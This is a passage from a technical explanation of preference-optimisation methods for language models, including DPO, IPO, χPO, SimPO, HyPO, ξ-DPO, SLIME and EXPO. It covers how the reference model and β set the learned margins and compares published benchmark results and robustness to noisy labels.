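In the egg example, where 62 judges in 100 preferred the chosen response, the implicit margin settled at 5. In general, the margin at which DPO settles depends on β and on how far the judges agree. If a fraction p of judges prefers the chosen response, and the data contain their judgements in that proportion, the average loss for the pair is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

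Its derivative with respect to the implicit margin m is −β(p − σ(βm)), which is zero when σ(βm) = p. Solving for m gives

$$m^* = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The constraint toward the reference model weakens as the preference probability p rises. At β = 0.1, the best margin is 22 for p = 0.9, 46 for p = 0.99 and infinite for p = 1. At a margin of 22, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are already 3.6 billion times those under the reference model. Raising β to 0.5 divides the finite margins by five but leaves the margin at p = 1 infinite.

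The problem here is less the KL penalty than the Bradley-Terry model, which can represent a unanimous preference only as an infinite reward gap. An infinite gap outweighs any finite penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the logit, which magnifies differences between probabilities near certainty. Raising the share of judges who favour a response from 90% to 99% adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 92%.

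Limited data make this much worse. Even if only 80% of judges prefer one response to the other, a dataset with a single judgement per pair shows perfect agreement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less exposed because developers regularise the separate reward model, which then underfits and gives unanimous pairs a finite reward gap. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

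In practice the margins stay finite because developers stop training after a few passes through the data. Pairs also share the model's parameters, so conflicting judgements on similar prompts can limit each other's margins. β still affects training, because a higher β makes a pair's weight fade at a smaller margin.

### A finite target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the share of judges who prefer one response to another, where DPO in effect uses the logit of that share. A response's reward becomes the probability that it beats a random response from the data. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so no difference in reward can outweigh every possible penalty for moving away from the reference model.

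The loss follows from entering each recorded pair twice, once in each order. With τ in the role of β, the margin has a target of 1/τ when the chosen response comes first and 0 when the rejected one does. Averaging the two squared errors gives

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(m-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2 + m^2\Big] = \Big(m-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

At τ = 0.1 the target margin is 5. If the margin exceeds 5, the loss pushes it back down, which the DPO loss never does for a pair with one judgement. When several judges compare a pair and a fraction p of them prefers the chosen response, their judgements have a target of 5 and the others have a target of −5. The margin that minimises the loss is then (2p − 1)/(2τ).

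| Share preferring the chosen response | Best margin in DPO, β = 0.1 | Best margin in IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a problem with three possible responses, a, b and c. The data contained one judgement per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO produced a model that always chose a, whatever the value of τ. With IPO and a strong constraint, the model stayed close to the reference model, which chose all three equally often. The tests involved no language models, so they confirm the algebra but don't show that models trained with IPO write better answers.

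IPO also has drawbacks. With one judgement per pair, every pair has the same target, so a pair with an obviously wrong egg answer and a pair with a slightly weaker poem are both trained toward a margin of 5. That margin makes the rejected response about 148 times less likely relative to the chosen one. This may be too small a reduction for a dangerous answer that a developer wants to eliminate, and lowering τ would also raise the target for the poems.

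More fundamentally, a finite margin does not guarantee that the model stays close to the reference model. The margin is a difference between two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −10 and −15 give the same margin as +5 and 0. In the first case, both responses have become far less likely, and their probability has moved to responses outside the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution only if the data can include every response that the reference model can write. In their counterexample, the data cover two of three responses, so the loss fixes the ratio between those two but allows the third to have any probability.

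### A heavier charge for rare responses

Huang and colleagues address responses outside the dataset. They argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure of distance for training on a fixed dataset, because its penalty is too small for responses that the reference model rarely writes.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in 10,000 times and training raises this to half the time. The KL divergence is about 3.9, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.39 units of reward. If the fitted reward for that response is 1 too high, moving half the output to it appears to gain 0.5, which exceeds the penalty, so training still favours the move. Yet the coverage coefficient is now about 2,500, and the bound on the reward error is 50 times what it was. The penalty grew with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the possible error grew much faster.

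The χ²-divergence from the reference model equals the coverage coefficient $C^{\pi}$ up to constants, so a penalty of β$C^{\pi}$ depends on the same quantity as the error bound, √$C^{\pi}$ ε. The bound minus the penalty is therefore at most ε²/(4β), however far the model moves from the reference. A KL penalty does not offset the error bound in this way.

Turning this into a DPO-like loss takes one change. Write z for the ratio π/$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of a response. DPO compares β log z for the two responses, and χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) compares βφ(z):

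$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\phi(z_c)-\beta\phi(z_r)\big), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The link function φ converts a probability ratio z into an implied reward. Its z term comes from the χ² penalty and its log z term from a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty because, with the χ² penalty alone, the best model may give some responses zero probability, where the formula linking rewards to probabilities breaks down. They also clip the difference inside σ at twice the largest possible reward, so that a pair whose labels all agree cannot keep changing the model indefinitely.

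With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal model under a KL penalty can make a response up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as the reference model does. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is around 11 times, up to a constant factor. The mixed penalty still lets a response become about 22,000 times less likely. This asymmetry makes sense because errors in a response's reward do little harm once the model has stopped producing it.

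### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem compares the χPO model π̂ with any other model π\*. Let J be a model's average true reward, n the number of pairs and R the largest possible reward. With a suitable β, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor for the number of candidate models,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}}{n}}$$

The guarantee requires the data to cover only π\*, a condition theorists call single-policy coverage. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any model whose responses the data cover well, including the reference model, whose coverage coefficient is 1. The corresponding guarantees for DPO require the data to cover every model that training could produce, which a realistic dataset never does.

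A small example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference. A prompt has four possible responses. One is common and decent, one is common and worthless, and two are very rare, of which one is excellent and the other worthless. With 100 pairs, there is a chance of about 13% that neither rare response appears in the data, which then cannot reveal which of the two is excellent. Suppose the fitted reward gets them the wrong way round. At β = 0.1 the formulas give these probabilities:

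| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Common, worthless | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare, worthless | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |

The average true reward is 0.20 under DPO, compared with 0.26 under the reference model and 0.47 under χPO. DPO also makes every response in the data less likely, including the decent one that raters preferred. This fall in the probability of the chosen responses is called likelihood displacement. Raising β to 0.2 undoes much of the damage, and DPO then gives the decent response 83% of the time. But Huang and colleagues show that DPO approaches the best covered response far more slowly than χPO as the data grow, and they construct a harder case in which no value of β makes DPO work. Adding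 an SFT loss to DPO also fails in that case.

The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the pairs come from the reference model, and that the language model can represent the ideal solution. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a guarantee of this kind for preferences that can run in cycles. The best β depends on the coverage of π\*, which nobody knows, and they say it is unclear how to choose β from data. The factor e²ᴿ is about 22,000 at R = 5, so the bound describes how error shrinks with more data but isn't useful for estimating the error's actual size. The theorem also applies to the exact optimum of the loss, not to a model partway through training.

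KL regularisation does better under another assumption. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) discusses guarantees that require good coverage only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This requirement is stronger than it sounds, because a small divergence allows a huge probability ratio. Moving 1% of the output to a response that the reference model gives once in a billion times produces a divergence of only 0.15 but a ratio of ten million. Whether KL regularisation suffices therefore depends on how likely training is to find such responses.

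Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, using three random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives percentage win rates against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

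The two methods are indistinguishable at the usual setting, shown in the first row. χPO does better when the constraint is loose or training runs long, so it is less sensitive to bad settings, but its best result isn't clearly higher. Part of its advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, which constrains χPO more strongly, and the χPO models did stay closer to the reference model. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, although the values in the table differ only by a factor of ten.

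### How strong the anchor should be

None of this theory gives developers a specific value for β. The best-known early search for one is *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Liu, Liu and Cohan ran DPO on UltraFeedback with two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, Mistral and Tülu 2, using each model's own SFT version as the reference. They measured performance by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

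| β | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

Developers at the time commonly set β to 0.1. Lowering β, which weakens the constraint, improved results up to a point, but the best value was close to values that did harm. For Tülu 2, halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 left the model worse than before preference training, and halving it again made the output useless. The exact best values are of historical interest, since they depend on the model, the learning rate and the length of training. Training also can't have reached the theoretical optimum at these values. At β = 0.01, the optimal margin for a preference shared by 90% of judges is 220, and no usable model is that far from its starting point.

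A weaker constraint is useful partly because it lets the model rank more preference pairs correctly. Before training, Mistral gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in only 43.5% of validation pairs. Training reverses the order in the other pairs only when the implicit margin exceeds the reference model's preference for the rejected response. The share of correctly ranked pairs rose to only 49.5% at β = 0.1, but reached 60.5% with the weaker constraint of β = 0.01. At β = 0.005 it rose further to 70.4%, even though the answers got worse.

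Part of the damage came from a few tokens. As β fell, the log-probabilities of some tokens changed drastically. The end-of-response token's dropped the most, which made outputs longer. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so it can be moderate even when a single token's probability changes enormously. Removing the reference model from the loss without replacing it did worse than well-tuned DPO, scoring 12.84 with outputs about twice as long.

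### Which model to anchor to

The DPO loss works with any reference model that can assign probabilities to responses, not only the one that training starts from. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger reference models: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.55 on the same benchmark, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table shows the best result over all values of β.

| Model in training | Its own SFT version as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
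|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each model gained from one of the stronger references and did worse with the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference needs to be similar to the model in training, since Mistral Instruct shares a base model with the Mistral being trained, and Tülu 2 comes from Llama 3's predecessor. This is a guess based on four combinations. Llama 3 gained from Tülu 2 even though the two split text into tokens differently, so a shared vocabulary is not necessary.

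The gain for Mistral seems to come more from imitating the reference model than from learning preferences better. With Mistral Instruct as the reference, β = 10 still gave a score of 18.74. At that setting, the best margin for a preference shared by 90% of judges is only 0.22, so the ideal model is almost a copy of the reference. The best score, 20.25, was also just below the reference model's own 20.55. A developer who has a stronger model of the same size could start from it instead.

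A reference model can also be weak in a way that benchmarks don't reveal. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) examines distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Distillation keeps a model's common behaviours but tends to lose its rare ones, and developers often run preference training afterwards with the distilled model as the reference. If a desirable behaviour has almost vanished from the reference model, the model in training rarely produces it, so reinforcement learning has few chances to reward it. Even when the behaviour does appear, the KL penalty for making it common is very large.

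When DPO training starts from the reference model, every margin is zero and every pair has full weight. Cha and Cho argue that pairs receive almost no gradient when the chosen response is very rare under the reference model, but this can happen only later in training, and how far the gradient shrinks depends on β. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of one in a billion and the rejected one a probability of one in ten. Making the two equally likely takes a margin of 18.4. By then the pair keeps 27% of its starting weight at β = 0.1, but only about one five-thousandth at β = 0.5. With a poor reference model, a high β can therefore stop training from recovering a rare behaviour, while a low β mostly slows the recovery.

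Cha and Cho recommend running preference training on the larger model before distilling it. They first tested both orders on artificial data with eight clusters, of which the fuller reference model covered six and the distilled one covered three or four. They then tested them on SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Models that had preference training after distillation earned lower rewards, produced the target behaviour less precisely and varied more between runs. Since the recommended order applies preference training to a larger model, some of its advantage with language models could come from size rather than from the behaviours the reference model retained.

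Using several reference models might seem a way to fill such gaps. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* derives the exact solution when the objective charges for a weighted sum of KL divergences, with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one. The sum is equivalent to a charge for distance from a single combined model:

$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}(y\mid x)^{\alpha_i}$$

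This is a weighted geometric mean, so one very low probability greatly lowers the result. If two equally weighted models give a response probabilities of one in ten and one in a billion, the combined value before rescaling is one in 100,000, whereas an ordinary average would be one in 20. If a distilled model has lost a behaviour, combining it with a fuller model therefore restores that behaviour only in part, and the combination is a worse anchor for it than the fuller model alone.

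## The case for weakening or removing the reference model

DPO rewards changes in a model's probabilities relative to whichever reference model the developer picks. Once trained, the model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Critics of the reference model therefore argue that training should act on those probabilities directly.

### A relative reward and an absolute choice

The implicit margin m can be split into a part for the trained model and a part for the reference model:

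$$m = d - d_{\mathrm{ref}}, \qquad d = \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{ref}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

Suppose the reference model favours the three-minute answer to the egg question by 4 log-units, so $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ = −4 and the wrong answer is 55 times as likely as the right one. Training raises d to −1. The implicit margin is now −1 − (−4) = +3, so DPO treats the pair as correctly ranked and reduces its weight. But the trained model is still 2.7 times as likely to write the wrong answer as the right one.

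Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. Their example makes the effect look large because it uses β = 1, where a pair with a margin of 3 keeps only 9% of its starting weight. The same pair keeps 85% at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.01, so at the usual settings DPO would continue to push it in the right direction. The effect becomes serious when the reference model favours the rejected response by tens or hundreds of log-units, which is common for long responses.

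The mismatch can also persist at the optimum. If 55 judges in 100 prefer the chosen response, the best margin at β = 0.1 is 2. With $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ = −4, d then settles at −2, and the ideal model is still seven times as likely to write the rejected response. Defenders of the reference model can reply that it is meant to have this effect, since a near tie among judges is weak evidence against it. If 90 judges in 100 agree, d settles at 18 and the mismatch disappears.

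The mismatch is common in practice. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. However, ranking more recorded pairs correctly does not guarantee better answers. When Liu and colleagues lowered β to 0.005, their Mistral model's ranking improved but its answers got worse.

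### SimPO

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability of a response's tokens as its reward. With |y| for the number of tokens, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here β only scales the reward, because there is no reference model to move away from. The constant γ is a target margin, the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

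Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −45. The rejected response is far more probable as a whole only because it is shorter. The chosen response has the higher average log-probability per token, at −0.8 against −0.9. If the loss used the totals, the model would have to inflate the probability of long responses to rank this pair correctly. Meng and colleagues found that removing the division by length led to longer and worse answers.

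With β = 2 and γ = 1, the expression inside σ is 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, and the loss is 1.17. The pair reaches its target when the averages differ by 0.5, which makes the chosen response's tokens about 1.65 times as probable as the rejected one's on a geometric average. The pair still has half of its maximum weight at that point, so training can still widen the gap.

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and other methods on UltraFeedback prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% for Mistral 7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO. For the instruct version, the rates were 32.1% and 26.8%. IPO, which puts a finite limit on the margin, did worse than DPO on both models, at 11.8% and 20.3%. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers from 1 to 10, SimPO and DPO scored nearly the same.

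Yuan and colleagues later compared the two methods on the same two Mistral models and two Llama 3 models, and SimPO beat DPO by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The comparison was not fully independent, because they used some of the models Meng and colleagues had released. The advantage seems real, but it isn't clear that it comes from removing the reference model. SimPO also divides by length and adds a target margin, and a developer could make both changes to DPO. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference model without replacing it, the result was worse than well-tuned DPO.

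### Memory and drift

Training without a reference model means holding one fewer model in memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, or one to two bytes per parameter. A developer using DPO can also avoid most of this memory use, because the reference model never changes and the pairs are fixed. One pass before training can compute the reference model's log-probabilities, and training then needs only two stored numbers per pair. SimPO's certain saving over DPO is therefore that extra pass.

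The SimPO loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues still report a low KL divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models to forgetting. These factors would also limit drift in a DPO run, and they offer less protection when a developer trains for longer or on a narrow dataset. The *Guide* warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive.

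There are signs of a small drop in performance even in ordinary runs. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. SimPO's average was 0.5 to 1.9 points below DPO's for three of the four models and 0.4 points above it for the fourth. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO's average was slightly below the model's score before preference training.

### Using the reference model only when it agrees

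Yuan and colleagues' own method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), is a compromise. It keeps the reference model for pairs where that model already favours the chosen response and ignores it elsewhere. The loss replaces $d - d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with

$$d - \max\{0,\, d_{\mathrm{ref}}\}$$

The table applies this rule to the egg pair and to an invented pair on which the reference model was right. Each of the last three columns shows the number that a method multiplies by β and puts inside σ, so a lower number means a stronger push. The column without a reference leaves out SimPO's division by length and its target margin.

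| Pair | $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | d | DPO | No reference | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference favours the rejected response | −4 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Reference favours the chosen response | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

HyPO always takes the lower of the other two values, so it pushes at least as hard as either DPO or a loss with no reference. Its best model has d equal to logit(p)/β when the reference model favours the rejected response, and higher than that when the reference model favours the chosen one. In effect, the reference model affects the loss only when it agrees with the label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this could amplify a wrong label when the reference model correctly favours the other response.

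Their controlled comparison changed only this rule. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on example conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback for one epoch with either DPO or HyPO, at β = 0.01 and with the SFT model as the reference. They also tried DPO with an added SFT loss on the chosen response, at the best of five strengths. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, and the last column gives the share of held-out pairs in which the model assigned the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

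| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Correctly ranked pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO with SFT loss | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |
| HyPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |

HyPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons on 805 questions. The standard error is under 2 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the result, though variation between training runs might. The two methods took almost the same time to train. Because HyPO pushes harder than DPO at the same β, a fairer test would include DPO with a constant offset that pushes equally hard on average. That would show whether the benefit comes from treating the two kinds of pair differently.

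The headline results are larger but harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, using a version of HyPO that adds a constant margin and takes a SimPO-trained model as its reference. For Llama 3 8B, that version reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.7%, compared with 30.7% for SimPO and 28.8% for the basic version of HyPO. HyPO therefore beat SimPO on this measure only with a SimPO-trained reference model.

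They also found that the SimPO-trained reference still gave the rejected response a higher total log-probability in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, which they take as evidence that a better reference cannot fix the mismatch. But a long chosen response usually has a lower total log-probability than a short rejected one, whatever their quality. SimPO trains on the average log-probability per token, so its objective does not push the model to correct those cases.

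### A margin that is easier to set

SimPO's two constants are hard to tune because a value that works on one dataset can work badly on another. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, used SimPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on pairs with narrow reward gaps. Raising γ from 1 to 6 cut the model's win rate from 49% to 3%. On pairs with wide gaps, the same increase changed the win rate by only about one point.

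They explain this by comparing SimPO with a length-normalised version of DPO. The two losses are identical for a pair if

$$\gamma = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$$

SimPO behaves as if it had a reference model that favoured every chosen response by the same amount. No real model does that, and the best amount to use depends on the dataset.

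Fan and colleagues' method, ξ-DPO, replaces the difference between the two averages with a ratio. With $a_c$ and $a_r$ for the average log-probabilities of the two responses, the loss is

$$\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(\xi - \frac{a_c - a_r}{|a_c + a_r|}\right)^2$$

The ratio lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels out of it. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero, so a pair that has passed the target ξ hardly affects training. If the chosen response's average is −0.8 and the rejected one's is −0.9, the ratio is 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06. To reach a target of 0.35, the rejected response's average must be about twice as far below zero as the chosen one's.

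The developer computes the ratio for every pair under the starting model and sets ξ to a high percentile of those ratios. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile for datasets built with a strong reward model, which tend to have narrow gaps, and the 99.9th percentile for the others. This rule avoids a search over two constants, but the developer still has to decide which kind of dataset they have. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. AlphaDPO is a variant of SimPO that brings back a reference model to adjust the target margin for each pair.

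| Model (instruct version) | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, pairs from a stronger reward model | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |

ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points. AlphaDPO also beat SimPO on every row, which suggests that the reference model contains useful information about individual pairs that a single constant discards. For Llama 3, better pairs mattered more than any change of loss, raising even DPO's score by 11.7 points.

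When Fan and colleagues removed LeakyReLU, the score in the second row fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the model's score before training. They attribute the drop to the squared loss, which without LeakyReLU pulls pairs that have passed the target back towards it. This is probably not the whole explanation, because IPO also pulls such pairs back, yet it scored 40.6% on the same model and data.

### Replacing the anchor with other safeguards

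SimPO and ξ-DPO both allow likelihood displacement, because they only compare the two responses. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, keep the reference model out but add separate protection against this. Their loss has three terms:

- an SFT term that raises the probability of the chosen response
- a penalty that grows steeply when tokens in the rejected response become very improbable, since these tokens often include correct grammar and sound reasoning
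- a margin term that pushes the two responses apart

If Δ is the difference between the two average log-probabilities, the margin term is proportional to

$$\max(0,\; 1.5 - \Delta)\;\sigma\big(-2.5(\Delta - 1)\big)$$

The first factor stops the push completely at a difference of 1.5, whereas SimPO never stops it completely. The second reduces the push gradually around a difference of 1. The term equals 1.39 at a difference of 0, 0.25 at a difference of 1, and zero from 1.5 onwards.

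Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback with each method. Each cell gives the MT-Bench score, then the Arena-Hard win rate in per cent.

| Model | SFT only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.56 / 7.5 | 4.92 / 11.1 | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.49 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 / 32.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.93 / 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.71 / 7.6 | 5.15 / 11.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

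SLIME had the best MT-Bench score on all three models. On Arena-Hard, the error ranges of SLIME and DPO overlap on all three, and DPO had the higher score on Llama. SimPO did much worse than in the earlier studies and nearly collapsed on Gemma. Afanasyev and Iov set its γ to 0.2 for all three models, which is outside the recommended range. The results therefore show how badly SimPO can fail without tuning, but they are not a fair comparison with a well-tuned SimPO.

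Removing the SFT term hurt SLIME most, cutting Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21. SLIME therefore works without a reference model partly because the SFT term anchors it to the chosen responses. It also has seven constants to set, so it loses much of SimPO's simplicity.

### Whether training can run to convergence

Defenders of the reference model reply that without one, the developer has to know when to stop training. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) write in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that "training until convergence is never feasible with SimPO" because the model would overfit. They give no experiment for this claim, but the SimPO loss supports it. With one judgement per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, and no part of it depends on the starting model.

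Hu and colleagues themselves show that DPO's reference model does not remove this problem. With one judgement per pair, the reference model does not affect which model minimises the loss, so their objection to SimPO also applies to DPO.

Hu and colleagues also prove that DPO and IPO cannot improve a model where it is weak without changing it where it is already right. If the reference model in the recipe example already used grams 60% of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer them, DPO at β = 0.1 would raise this to 99%, because moving away from the reference can always lower its loss further.

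Their remedy, EXPO, keeps the reference model but changes what it does. In one version, the loss for a pair is

$$\Big(\sigma(d) - \big[\lambda\,\sigma(d_{\mathrm{ref}}) + (1-\lambda)\big]\Big)^2$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the reference model. Over many judgements, the target for σ(d) becomes a weighted average of the reference model's preference and the judges'. In the recipe example both are 60%, so the model stays where it is. For the egg pair with one judgement and λ = 0.5, the target is 0.51, which leaves the right answer very slightly ahead. EXPO therefore acts on the model's own probabilities, as the critics want, and still has a finite target that depends on the reference model.

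On AlpacaEval 2, this version gave Llama 3 8B a length-controlled win rate of 20.3%, compared with 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. EXPO and DPO had the same raw win rate, 14.6%, so EXPO's gain over DPO appears only after correcting for length. Hu and colleagues also report that EXPO beat SimPO on Anthropic's dialogues with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Like IPO's loss, the loss above constrains only the balance between the two recorded responses. A second version of EXPO adds a penalty computed on responses generated by the reference model.

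## Which approach copes with wrong labels

Nobody knows which labels are wrong in ordinary preference data, so a higher benchmark score cannot show that a method copes with them. Researchers therefore start from labels they treat as correct and flip a known share. Gao and colleagues, who estimated in a 2024 study that 20 to 40% of alignment pairs are noisy, tested both pair selection and stronger regularisation toward the reference model in this way. Their result is early and comes from small models, but it compares the two approaches on the same data.

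### Filtering and anchoring on the same data

Gao and colleagues trained T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, on the Reddit summaries and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogues. For each prompt, the SFT model generated eight responses, which they grouped at random into four pairs. They used an 11-billion-parameter model, T5-XXL, as the gold reward, both to determine which response in each pair was truly better and, after training, to measure how often the DPO model's answers beat the SFT model's.

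Gao and colleagues corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise draws each label from the Bradley-Terry model, so close pairs get a wrong label most often. Dividing the reward gap by a temperature sets the overall flip rate.
- Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each response's gold reward and prefers the higher total, which imitates labelling by an inaccurate reward model.

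At the same overall flip rate, the three types of noise did similar harm. Below a rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model beat the SFT model more than half the time. Training did harm only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

Raising β did not reduce the damage from wrong labels, and on the summaries it sometimes made results worse under random and stochastic noise. Raising the rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting, clearly made results worse.

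The filter did better. Gao and colleagues computed a confidence for each pair, σ(gold reward gap), and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the data, which they did not replace, but the win rate still rose on both tasks and at every flip rate under stochastic and Gaussian noise. The filter did not help under random noise. A threshold of 0.99 left so little data that performance fell in every condition.

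### Why the filter missed random flips

A confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. The table shows what a filter at that threshold removes under two kinds of noise. The stochastic rates assume a temperature of 1, and the random rate is set at 20% for comparison.

| True reward gap | Wrong labels, stochastic noise | Wrong labels, random noise | Kept at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 20% | no |
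| 1 | 27% | 20% | no |
| 3 | 5% | 20% | yes |

With stochastic noise, every pair the filter keeps has a flip rate below 20%, and most of the errors are in the pairs it removes. With random noise, the kept pairs are exactly as noisy as the removed ones. Gao and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the noise before and after filtering. The filter also becomes less effective as the temperature rises. They needed a temperature of 3.9 to make 40% of the summary labels wrong, and at that temperature even a pair with a gap of 3 gets the wrong label 32% of the time.

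Filtering did not raise the win rate under random noise, which makes that condition a useful control. The filter selected pairs by their gold reward gaps, so it favoured wide gaps there too. Any benefit from wide gaps themselves was therefore at most large enough to offset the lost data, and the gains under the other two kinds of noise probably came from removing wrong labels.

The main caveat is that the filter's confidence came from the gold reward model. The filter therefore had access to the true reward gap of every pair, which no developer has, and regularisation with β had no comparable advantage. The gold model also judged the final answers, so filtering and evaluation relied on the same preferences.

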